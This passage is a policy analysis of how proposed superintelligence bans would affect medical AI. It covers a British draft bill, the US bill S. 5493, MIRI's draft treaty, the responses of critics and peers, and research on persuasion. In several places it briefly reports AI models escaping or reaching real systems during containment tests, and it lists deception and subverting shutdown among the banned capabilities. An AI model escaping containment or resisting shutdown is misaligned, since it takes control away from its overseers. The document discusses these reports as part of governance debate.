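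Most drug companies would be more likely to improve a precursor skill as a side effect than on purpose. A company might train a general model to design medicines unaided and find that it had also become better at designing poisons. Clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence, so the benefits could still matter in a recklessness case. The court would have to decide whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead, and the company's lawyer could argue that a reasonable person would accept a very small risk for a promising cancer drug.

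Still, the prosecution would begin with a considerable advantage. If the work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume there was a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. A breach of the clause 13 precautions connected with that risk would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The draft also lists matters the court must consider, including the company's extra precautions and any warnings it ignored, but the list does not include the good the company hoped to do.

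A careful developer who kept data on poisons because it was needed for a drug-safety model might have a "reasonable excuse" for breaching the precautions and so avoid a fine. But the draft does not extend that excuse to the recklessness offence, so the developer could still be prosecuted for recklessness, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a drug company with annual sales of £40 billion, the maximum would be £4 billion. After a conviction, the court would have to order that the models, datasets and research records involved be forfeited, and then destroyed unless they were needed as evidence. There is no exception for records that other medical researchers could use.

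Employees who took part in the work could also be guilty. To escape conviction, a scientist would have to show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft provides for a self-reporting scheme for accidents, but ministers would have six months after the bill became law to create it, while the offences would take effect after three months.

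The draft restricts users much less than developers. It bans deploying or operating superintelligence, but it has no general ban on using a model that merely has a precursor skill. A British biologist could therefore keep using an American company's general-purpose model, unless the model met the definition of superintelligence or the home secretary ordered her to stop. The company would commit no offence if it did all its work outside the UK.

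All of this describes ControlAI's draft. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill Sobel introduced is the same, except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities", which should make no legal difference, but other clauses may differ. The draft would need some changes because it has errors in its cross-references. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

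### Possession and weapons in the American bill

The American bill, S. 5493, is stricter about precursors. According to Reason, it defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including deployment within a company.

Two of the six are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: the ability to deceive humans, to modify an AI's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' announcement lists among the dangerous abilities they want to ban.

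The weapons characteristic could cause the most trouble for biologists. In biosecurity debates, "uplift" usually means help beyond what a person could get from existing sources such as a search engine. A narrow model that helped a chemist design molecules might well provide uplift, even if it could do nothing alone. The British draft would not usually treat such a model as having a precursor skill, because the skill has to be independent. In America, its developer would probably have to argue that a program limited to chemistry could never lead to superintelligence, and so falls outside the general definition of a precursor. That argument is sensible, but a court might decide that the sponsors had settled the question by listing the characteristic.

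The ban on possession would affect hospitals that download an open model and run it on their own computers, often to keep patients' records private. The ban on funding could apply to a charity that paid for a project using a forbidden model. As in Britain, the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Individuals could go to prison, and organisations would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

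How the bill defines superintelligence is less clear. Sanders and Casar's summary, released with their 3 September announcement, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Associated Press received the bill before its introduction on 23 September, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Roll Call also uses "exceeds". The sponsors may have narrowed the definition in those three weeks, or the reporters may have shortened it. A research assistant that was only as good as a typical graduate in most subjects might be banned under "match or exceed" but allowed under "exceeds".

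The summary also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. A company therefore couldn't make a general model legal just by instructing it to answer only biology questions, because a user with access to the model could remove the instruction.

The pause on advanced AI is easier to apply, and most specialised medical models fall below its threshold. Once the pause ended, developers of larger models would need approval before release and, according to Roll Call, would also have to submit a plan before starting work. A drug company that wanted a better general model would have to wait for Congress to create a department, for the department to make rules, and then for its officials to approve the model.

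The summary suggests that some general models could stay in use. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model might become legal once its developer had removed its hacking ability. That could work well for a model that reads medical literature. Removing a model's ability to help with biological weapons would do more harm to medical research, because much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccines and gene therapy.

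The sponsors did not discuss that drawback when they announced the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents biology only as a danger. It warns that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and that this shows AI could help make weapons capable of killing tens of millions. It does not identify the viruses, but in 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, partly because such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. If the sponsors meant that work, the viruses they cited as a danger came from medical research.

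The sponsors' summary and the accounts from the Associated Press, Roll Call and Reason mention no exemption for medicine or research. The sponsors had good reason to publicize one, especially when Casar spoke to reporters about medical breakthroughs, so S. 5493 probably doesn't have one. Press accounts of a long bill can omit a short clause, however.

### A treaty with a medical carve-out

The clearest legal protection for medicine is in a draft agreement from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It was published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

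The 2025 version of *An International Agreement* includes a complete draft treaty, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the treaty limits the computation used in training. Developers could use up to 10^22 operations to train a model without permission. They would need approval for between 10^22 and 10^24, and anything above 10^24 would be illegal.

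Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery is "permitted and encouraged", provided that it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions to the computing limits for activities it considers safe, and names medical technology as an example. An exception could let a developer exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, or create a presumption in favour of approval below that limit.

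Medical researchers would need these exceptions because the treaty's limits are so low. AlphaFold 2 would need no permission, though its training may have used as much as three-quarters of the amount allowed without approval. The protein model ESMC 6B would need approval, and Evo 2's training would have exceeded the legal maximum more than twice over. So the treaty, despite promising to protect medicine, would prohibit Evo 2 unless officials made an exception, while the American pause would allow it.

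Approval would also require American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present and to consent in writing before training began. The developer would have to provide the code and give officials supervised access to all the training data. If a group of hospitals wanted to train a large model on patients' records, foreign inspectors could therefore see those records, although the treaty's commentary calls for access logs and other safeguards for health information. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, so a biologist who invented a better method for a large protein model would have to get it added to the list before using it.

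The exceptions are also discretionary. The technical body "may" grant them, and either the United States or China could veto its decision. Its director-general could lower the computing limits immediately in response to a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it. A medical purpose would be no defence for a laboratory that trained above the legal limit without authorisation, because the treaty would treat such training as an attempt to build superintelligence. Clause 7(3) of the British draft has much the same effect.

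People could keep using general-purpose models that existed when the treaty took effect, and developers could train them further, using up to 10^23 operations. Scientists could therefore keep the assistants they had, but might never get much better ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but think the danger justifies the loss.

Even that permission may be out of date. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty around the models of 2025, and they write that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that meets the condition, a treaty written today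 would have to restrict some models that scientists already use.

### Three systems under the three texts

The table shows how each draft ban would apply to AlphaFold 2, a hospital classifier that detects tumours, and a recent general-purpose model that chooses molecules and plans experiments for a drug company.

| System | British draft | American bill | Treaty design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Legal, perhaps with light precautions | Almost certainly legal | Legal without approval |
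| Hospital image classifier | Legal | Legal, with some doubt if it updates itself | Legal without approval |
| General-purpose model directing drug research | Use probably legal, but training it to be better at a precursor skill could be a crime | Probably illegal if it displays any listed precursor | Existing model legal to use, but a successor above 10^24 operations needs an exception |

AlphaFold is "almost certainly" legal in America, but not certainly, because a person designing a toxin could also use a predicted structure. Prosecuting its developers for that would be absurd, and they could argue that predicting shapes gives very little help to someone who wants a weapon. That argument would be harder to make for a program that designed new proteins or searched directly for toxic molecules.

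The American bill could apply to the classifier only if the classifier can change itself. American regulators already let makers of medical AI agree in advance how their software may change after approval. Under a literal reading of the bill, a classifier that automatically retrained itself on new scans would be modifying its own functions. The sponsors surely had something more alarming in mind, and a short definition in the bill could remove the problem. The treaty's commentary addresses a similar concern by acknowledging that the treaty's definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover "image recognition systems".

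The American bill is the strictest on the general-purpose model because it would ban possession of any system with a listed precursor, whatever the owner used it for. GPT-6 Astra would be very hard to defend unless OpenAI first removed its hacking ability. In Britain the drug company could keep using the model, but the developer would have to worry about what it became capable of next. The treaty similarly distinguishes using a model from training one, but its test is a count of operations rather than dangerous skills.

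### Exempting medicine without exempting everything

Writing the promise into the bill would make it more credible, but an exemption for medical research would also create a loophole. An AI company could use it with little or no dishonesty. Amodei, for example, could sincerely describe Anthropic's next large model as a medical project, given what he believes about powerful AI and disease.

An exemption only for models whose main purpose is medicine would be harder to exploit, but it would exclude many of the models that doctors and biologists use. A court would also have to decide the main purpose of a system that can do almost anything. Clause 7(3) avoids this problem by making good purposes irrelevant.

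The British draft would leave scientists to judge whether their work is legal. A researcher would have to decide whether her model has a precursor skill, whether it has that skill independently, and whether an improvement would be "material". If she guesses wrong, she could face prison. A cautious university might cancel legal work rather than pay lawyers to check it. The home secretary could also add to the list of precursor skills with Parliament's approval, so work that lawyers had judged legal might later be banned.

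The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar conflict by allowing chemicals for certain purposes and limiting their quantity. Nitrogen mustard began as a weapon and became one of the first chemotherapy drugs. The convention lets countries make it for medical use, but each country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most restricted chemicals, including nitrogen mustard. That is too little for a large war, even if a government lies about its purpose.

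Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, and MIRI's treaty uses it in this way. But a medical exception could allow a developer to exceed the treaty's highest limit, and a single dangerous model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Safety would then depend on the officials supervising the work, who would have to tell a large medical model from a large general one under pressure from companies and patients.

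A legislator could instead exempt systems according to what they can do. For example, a clause could exempt software from the ban and the rules on precursors if it only interprets medical images or predicts protein structures, and cannot send commands to other systems. A general-purpose model would not qualify just by being called "medical." The hospital's lawyer could cite this clause, and ControlAI would give up very little, because its draft doesn't appear to be aimed at such software.

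The drafter would have to word the list carefully. An exemption for software that predicts the properties of molecules would also cover a program that searches for nerve agents. A list of exempt medical uses might also lead courts to infer that similar software in other sciences was not exempt, so the drafter would need to state that the listed uses were only examples.

Even a well-drafted exemption of this kind would not help a researcher who relies on GPT-6 to run a drug project. She would need a licence, as in the treaty, or a definition of superintelligence that clearly excluded GPT-6. A definition narrow enough to do that might also exclude the next model that the campaigners want to stop.

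## How opponents and legislators have responded

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former health minister, had put the question with ControlAI's support. Speakers on both sides mentioned medicine. Most had four minutes to speak, a minister replied, and there was no vote.

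### Protein folding in the House of Lords

Hunt told the House that he was "no Luddite" and that AI could boost the economy and improve public services, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He did not mention AI's uses in medicine, although ControlAI's statement does.

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, used Google DeepMind's five-level scale to classify AlphaFold as "narrow ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence in one field. He put general AI at the lowest level. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and asked instead for a commission on the ethics of general superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general systems. He was happy to leave narrow AI to the regulator of each field, such as the medicines regulator in healthcare.

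Tarassenko therefore accepts the distinction on which the medical assurance depends but still rejects the ban. His objection is about enforcement, and he never thought AlphaFold was in danger, so a promise to spare it does not win him over. His vocabulary is also awkward for the campaigns, because if AlphaFold is already a kind of superintelligence, "ban superintelligence" sounds like a threat to it, and campaigners have to keep adding the word "general".

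His rating of general AI soon looked out of date. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

The Bishop of Hereford made almost the same distinction as Tarassenko but reached the opposite conclusion. He welcomed AI in medical diagnostics and drug discovery, though he worried about jobs. He said many in the field feared "focused tools" less than an intelligence that could set its own goals. He saw an international moratorium as "the only safe way forward" until machines had something like wisdom and love and people could shut them down safely. His position is roughly the medical assurance that the campaigns would want a legislator to give.

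Lord Patel, a retired obstetrician, used protein folding to argue against a moratorium. He said scientists now need to learn how proteins cause or prevent disease, and could not do so unless Britain allowed "these technologies" to develop quickly. He did not say which technologies. If he meant successors to AlphaFold, a moratorium on superintelligence would not affect most of them. If he meant general systems that can reason about disease, he was denying that specialised tools are enough. Nobody in Hansard asks him to clarify, which would have been hard in a debate of four-minute speeches. Patel did accept that a system able to improve itself would be very dangerous, and he wanted regulation and cooperation with other countries.

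Lord Markham, a Conservative former health minister, said he had seen AI do good "first-hand in the health space". But he opposed a moratorium because he thought North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first if the West restricted itself, a concern that a medical exemption would not address.

Four speakers (Tarassenko, Patel, Markham and the bishop) brought up AI in health, and only the bishop among them backed a moratorium. The other peers who wanted one talked about loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. Ten speeches are too few to generalise from, but most of ControlAI's allies in the chamber did not bring up medicine, even though the group already had a talking point about it.

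Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, neither accepted nor expressly rejected a moratorium. She said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, because they understand the risks in their own sectors. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and would not speculate about legislation. She named scientific innovation among the benefits of AI but spent longer on growth, data centres and Britain's competitive position.

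Her approach has one advantage for medicine, which is that a hospital using AI to read scans already answers to a medical regulator and so needs no exemption. But the approach does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had made that complaint a few minutes earlier, arguing that regulating a system's use sector by sector cannot work once the system is more intelligent than its regulator.

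By September the peers had Sobel's bill to support. Baroness Foster, who had called for a prohibition in the January debate, was among the MPs and peers who asked Andy Burnham to back it. In their letter, which Stan quotes, they asked the government to build "a coalition of the willing" against a threat to national and international security. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Burnham had become prime minister since Lloyd's speech, but ministers still preferred something narrower, this time limited to national security risks.

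The government turned the bill down over method, without needing to accuse Sobel of blocking cures. Sobel's opening praise for AI in medicine did not persuade the government. If ministers legislate on national security alone, they may avoid the medical question, since few people would consider a cancer model a security matter. However, some cancer models would be a security matter if they also gave useful help with designing viruses.

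### Answers to the 2025 Statement

In the United States, think tanks and commentators published responses to the campaigns. The Future of Life Institute had put some effort into the promise of medical benefits in October 2025. Hardin presented the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond", and said the signatories were asking for this "rather than slowing down AI development". That is a large claim for a prohibition, and a critic could easily have attacked it.

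Early critics mostly ignored the promise of medical and scientific benefits. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the Statement opened to the public, called it a well-intentioned but futile and potentially dangerous attempt to halt technological progress. Critics who think a ban cannot stop the technology have no reason to care which parts of it would be exempt.

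Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited medicine in an article opposing a ban for The Dispatch, an American magazine. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), ITIF's summary of the article, says that prohibition "would halt scientific progress". It describes today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and says they are already driving breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. Castro proposed oversight instead, including audits of high-risk systems and monitoring of incidents.

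The summary contains no reply to the Statement's promise about AI tools. It also comes close to supporting the campaigners' case, because if today's tools are producing the breakthroughs, a ban on superintelligence need not stop them. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, an account of Castro's analysis, lists medical scans among the "tightly defined tasks" at which current AI excels, a claim consistent with Aguirre's position.

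Castro might answer that research on specialised tools can't be cleanly separated from research on the most advanced systems, so a ban on the latter would also slow the former. That would be a serious argument, given that general and specialised models are now used together in protein design. But he would have to make it, and the debate would then be about where the boundary lies instead of whether AI is good for medicine.

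His other claim, that current systems are not autonomous, was doubtful in December 2025 and looks more doubtful now. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported models that had reached real computer systems during tests meant to contain them.

### A vaccine argument against a treaty

ControlAI itself does not always give the assurance. Miotti (2026) argued for a treaty almost entirely on national security grounds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June article in the magazine Persuasion. He wrote about cyberattacks, chip factories and satellite images of data centres, and did not mention medicine.

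Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, replied the following month and raised the missing subject of medical benefits. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses. But they could use the same AI to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that worked against all such viruses, and he asks whether fear of the viruses should stop work on the vaccines.

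Kaplan also objects that no test would distinguish present systems from superintelligent ones, and that there is no way to tell research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced work. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the leading models off the market. This is a better objection than Castro's because it explains why someone might doubt even a sincere promise to protect medical AI.

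He goes too far when he says a ban would have to stop everything. AlphaFold and a hospital image classifier are easy to tell apart from a system that could overpower a government. He has a point about general models. His point also applies to the vaccine example, since a model good enough to design a universal vaccine would probably contain a lot of knowledge about viruses.

Some of the evidence in Kaplan's essay supports the campaigners. He reports that researchers across Stanford, including those in medical care and drug discovery, are delighted with what AI is doing for their work, and he credits "not superintelligence, but merely the current early wave" of systems. His largest example of lives saved is the self-driving car, which is not superintelligent either, and which he thinks could prevent most road deaths. Like Castro, Kaplan shows that AI already does a lot of good, which the campaigns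 also say. To argue against a ban, he also has to show that it would take these systems away, and for that he relies on the lack of a clear boundary between superintelligence and other AI.

### The viruses in Sanders's letter

Sanders gave opponents something much easier to criticize. Before announcing the bill, he wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asking them to pause AI development. He cited the incidents in which models had escaped from tests, as well as Stanford's announcement that researchers had made new viruses with AI's help.

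Londoño (2026) replied to Sanders on 13 August in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He pointed out that the Stanford viruses, which Sanders had cited as evidence of danger, infect bacteria. In the laboratory they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind, and they are a possible medicine. Londoño concluded that a pause "will stop these sorts of breakthroughs from happening".

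Three weeks later Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Sanders's office again presented AI-made viruses only as a threat. The sponsors could easily and truthfully have said that the technique is medically promising and that the same skill could help someone make a weapon. A reader who had seen Londoño's post would have found that warning more credible.

Londoño's own conclusion doesn't follow, however. The Stanford group designed its viruses with Evo, and even its larger successor, Evo 2, falls well below the threshold for the bill's pause. A pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not have affected the group's work. The bill's ban on systems that help with biological weapons is a greater worry for that kind of research, but Londoño wrote before the bill existed.

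The medical assurance could work well in a case like this. A sponsor could have said that the pause would not affect these models and cited the threshold. Without that assurance, Londoño's readers had no reason to think the pause would spare this research.

### Replies with and without the assurance

Castro responded for ITIF when the bill was announced. He argued first that "more capable AI systems could accelerate medical breakthroughs", and then that they could advance research, raise productivity and lower prices. Next, he said China would gain a strategic advantage because it would not stop. He described the benefits of AI as tangible and many of the worst risks as speculative.

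Other critics made different arguments. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion column on a conservative site, recommends regulation and security instead of a ban. In Reason, Schlangen objected that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, before it had done any harm, and that the bill's list of precursors already covers existing AI.

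| Reply | What it answers | Medical assurance in the proposal | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindplex, October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Other grounds: a ban is futile |
| ITIF, December 2025 | The 2025 calls for a ban | Yes, in the Statement | Ignores the assurance and warns of lost science |
| Persuasion, July 2026 | Miotti's treaty essay | No | Denies that anyone can draw the line |
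| Londoño, August 2026 | Sanders's letter | None that Londoño mentions | Says a pause would stop medical breakthroughs |
| ITIF, September 2026 | American bill | Not in the announcement | Implies that limited tools are not enough; also China |
| Townhall, September 2026 | American bill | Not in the announcement | Other grounds: regulation and security |
| Reason, November 2026 | American bill | Not in the announcement | Says the bill's line already takes in today's AI |

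The two ITIF replies are the most useful to compare because Castro wrote or spoke for both. He warned of medical losses in 2025, even though the proposal included an assurance that medicine would be protected, and again in 2026, when it did not. In 2026 he gave medicine more prominence and spoke of "more capable" systems, whereas in 2025 he had praised existing ones. The lack of an assurance might explain these changes.

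Other explanations are at least as good. Unlike the Statement, which was one sentence with no penalties, the bill would send people to prison and would pause the development of advanced models as well as ban superintelligence. A warning about "more capable AI" is more accurate for a proposal that would halt it. The bill also arrived two months before an election in which the cost of living mattered, and Castro said a ban made no sense for politicians focused on affordability. The bill's main sponsor is a socialist, whom libertarian writers would have opposed anyway.

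In the American case, Casar also offered some of the assurance when he told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, though the announcement did not mention this. The seven replies provide no evidence about any critics who read the Statement, found the promise reasonable and wrote nothing.

The campaigners' assurance did not stop Castro from raising the subject of cures. The American bill lacks such a promise, but the critics in the table did not make that their main objection. Schlangen built his case on the criminal law, and Townhall's contributor focused on security. No reply in the table quotes a campaigner's assurance and tries to refute it, so critics can apparently discuss medicine without addressing the promise.

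These critics also lose little by leaving medicine out. The argument about China and the argument that nobody could enforce a ban would be just as strong against a bill with a perfect medical exemption. An assurance about medicine can answer one objection, but most of these critics, like Markham in the Lords, seem to care more about their other objections.

### Jobs before cures

The industry's political spending is one indication of how much it relies on the objection that a ban would block cures. Leading the Future, a political fund with close ties to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm, planned with its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, to spend $140 million on the 2026 midterm elections. According to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*, the two groups were promoting AI's "economic upside" to voters while seeking allies in Congress to pass a single national law on AI. They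 also believed that people who used AI more would fear it less.

Cures do not appear in that account. Individual advertisements may have mentioned them, but the overall pitch was about prosperity. This is a little surprising from a group tied to Andreessen's firm, since Andreessen himself calls slowing AI down a form of murder.

The fund's choice not to campaign on medical cures makes sense if its main opponents are state legislators. In the spring of 2026 the industry was fighting differing state laws, and a rule about chatbots or data centres does not obviously delay a cancer drug. Few candidates were proposing to ban superintelligence, so the industry had little need for an argument against a ban. It may start citing potential cures if Casar's next bill gets further than the last one.

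Axios also reported two surveys. In the fund's own survey of 1,000 registered voters, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. In a Gallup survey, only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The questions differ, and the fund had an interest in a favorable result, but the economic pitch has clearly not persuaded young people.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

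Dario Amodei has described the medical benefits of powerful AI in more detail than any other head of a leading AI company. By autumn 2026 he was also asking governments to slow its development. In September he called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. On 30 November he published a second essay on the subject, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

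Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by explaining that he started out as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He joined the field of AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to speed up that work, and he still expects the benefits to be at least as great as he imagined then. He argues that how people build AI changes the chance of disaster, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds and treats whether to build it as only part of the question.

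Someone who wants cures has a reason to accept delay if a slower pace makes a catastrophe less likely, because the catastrophe would prevent those cures. Bostrom's second model has the same structure, and waiting can be the better choice there too.

Amodei wants Congress to give the American government the power to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. His company, Anthropic, has also slowed down a little on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the model will arrive six weeks late, in January, and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

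By Andreessen's reasoning, Amodei is now responsible for deaths. If superintelligence would save 12 million lives a year and the delay postpones it by the full six weeks, about 1.4 million lives would be lost. The field's actual delay is probably much shorter because other companies have not stopped, but a critic who accuses Sanders of blocking cures should have some complaint about Amodei too.

Sceptics have reasons to discount what he says. In July, Kaplan remarked that dramatic stories about the power of Anthropic's models were useful publicity ahead of its stock market flotation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted his calls to slow down with METR's finding that the company's pace of development had doubled, which a six-week delay does not offset.

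Campaigners for a ban were not satisfied either. Casar responded, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and AI safety experts warned that Amodei's proposals would still allow dangerous progress. Amodei and Casar disagree about more than speed. Amodei wants to reach powerful AI safely because he thinks it will do things for medicine that lesser systems can't, while Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Campaigners can quote Amodei on the danger, as Hunt did in the Lords, but not to support the claim that tools are enough.

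Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, also does not fit the view that industry stands for cures and campaigners for delay. He said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Hunt and Foster both cited him in the Lords, but neither mentioned that his laboratory had built AlphaFold.

A temporary halt of the kind Amodei proposes would also raise the boundary question, because drug companies have begun to use the most advanced general models. They would have to wait until the halt ended to get the next version, but laboratories could keep using the one they had. That would be easier to bear than a permanent ban, and a government might not need a medical exemption if everyone expected the halt to last only a few months.

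### Who speaks for patients

Castro, Londoño and Kaplan appeal to the interests of sick people, but none of them quotes a patient or a patients' organisation. Londoño comes closest, linking to a story from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, about an AI tool that helped find a life-saving medicine for a rare disease. The tool sounds more like the specialised software campaigners promise to protect than superintelligence.

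The campaigns have not done much better. Pierson, the computer scientist with a high risk of cancer, wrote as an individual about the pace of AI, and Javorsky, whose father had cancer, works for the institute that organised the Statement. On the other side, Lord Patel has had a long medical career, but he spoke for himself. Kaplan's Stanford colleagues told him how AI affected their research, not whether they would support a ban on superintelligence.

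Patients' organisations may have stayed out because they had more immediate priorities, such as access to existing drugs. The bills also looked unlikely to pass, so an organisation had little reason to risk its reputation on them. If a version of Casar's bill began to attract Republican votes, a cancer charity would want to know whether its researchers could keep using general-purpose models, and both sides would want its endorsement.

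## What research on persuasion suggests

The critics' replies don't show whether the medical assurance would have changed their readers' minds. Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments on a closely related choice, whether to mention the other side's best argument or leave it out. Their work has produced two conflicting predictions.

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that hearing a weak version of an opposing argument, together with a rebuttal, would help people resist the full argument later. He called this inoculation, comparing it to the way a vaccine helps the body resist a virus. If he was right, a voter who already knows that AlphaFold would stay legal should be harder to persuade when an opponent says that a ban would lead to deaths.

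The linguist George Lakoff gave American Democrats the opposite advice in his 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant!* He argued that denying an opponent's framing of an issue brings that framing to mind and strengthens it. By this reasoning, a campaigner who mentions medicine reminds people that superintelligence might cure them and invites them to judge the ban by its effect on medicine. An opponent can then avoid discussing the danger and argue about which medical systems the ban would really spare.

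### Mentioning an objection and answering it

In a typical experiment, one group reads only the case for a proposal. Another group reads a two-sided message, which makes the same case but also mentions an argument against the proposal. The researchers then compare how strongly each group agrees with the proposal.

Some two-sided messages only mention an objection, as when a campaigner says that some people hope superintelligence will cure cancer and then returns to the dangers. Others, called refutational messages, also explain why the objection fails. The campaigner might add, for example, that the ban would not affect the programs that chemists use to design cancer drugs.

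*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) used 17 different messages to compare three ways of handling an objection. Refuting the objection persuaded people more than ignoring it, and ignoring it worked better than mentioning it without an answer. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, found the same order.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis also agrees. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives his results as correlations, where zero means the two versions were equally persuasive. Compared with ignoring the objection, refuting it had an average effect of 0.08 across 42 studies, and merely mentioning it had an average effect of −0.05 across 65 studies. If the public were evenly divided on a ban, an effect of 0.08 would increase support by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, and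 one of −0.05 would reduce it by 4 or 5.

These averages are a poor guide to any one message. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 107 studies of both kinds of two-sided message, with 20,111 participants, and found an average effect of almost exactly zero (−0.002). They also calculated that the effect in the next similar study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. Adding an opposing argument to a campaign's message could therefore raise or lower support by more than 20 points.

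Part of that range comes from mixing the two kinds of message. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and narrowing the analysis to particular audiences or types of message seldom made the results dependable. Of the 93 averages they calculated this way, 90 had a likely range that still included both gains and losses. They warn against concluding that persuasion doesn't work, since two very good versions of a message can be equally effective.

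Most medical assurances do not fit neatly into either kind of two-sided message. ControlAI's campaign statement and the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence both speak well of medical AI, but neither mentions or refutes the objection that a ban would delay cures. Readers who have already thought of that objection may take either text as an answer to it, but others may see only a remark about medicine.

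The claim that tools would be enough is closer to a refutation, because it gives a reason to think people would give up little under the ban. Aguirre comes closer still in his longer argument, where he admits the delay and defends it. His answer resembles the messages that did well in the experiments more than any of the campaigns' other answers do, but it is in a book chapter, which few people will read before they sign a petition.

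O'Keefe's other reviews suggest that campaigns should be more specific. In 18 studies, messages with a detailed recommendation had an advantage of about 0.10 over messages with a general one. In another 18, messages that spelled out their supporting arguments had an advantage of about 0.14. A campaign might therefore persuade more people by saying "Image classifiers and protein models would stay legal because they cannot act by themselves" than by saying "medical AI would stay legal".

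Scholars of argument point out that each explicit claim gives an opponent something else to dispute, which they call enlarging the "disagreement space". O'Keefe found that explicit arguments were usually more persuasive anyway. But the experiments mostly measured agreement right after people had read a message, before anyone had attacked its weakest claim. Campaigners cannot count on their message going unanswered, and their claim about the boundary between legal and illegal AI is the easiest one for opponents to attack.

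### Answering before the attack

In inoculation studies, participants read a message that raises and answers an objection, and later read an opponent's case. Researchers then check whether these participants keep their original view better than people who had a different preparation or none.

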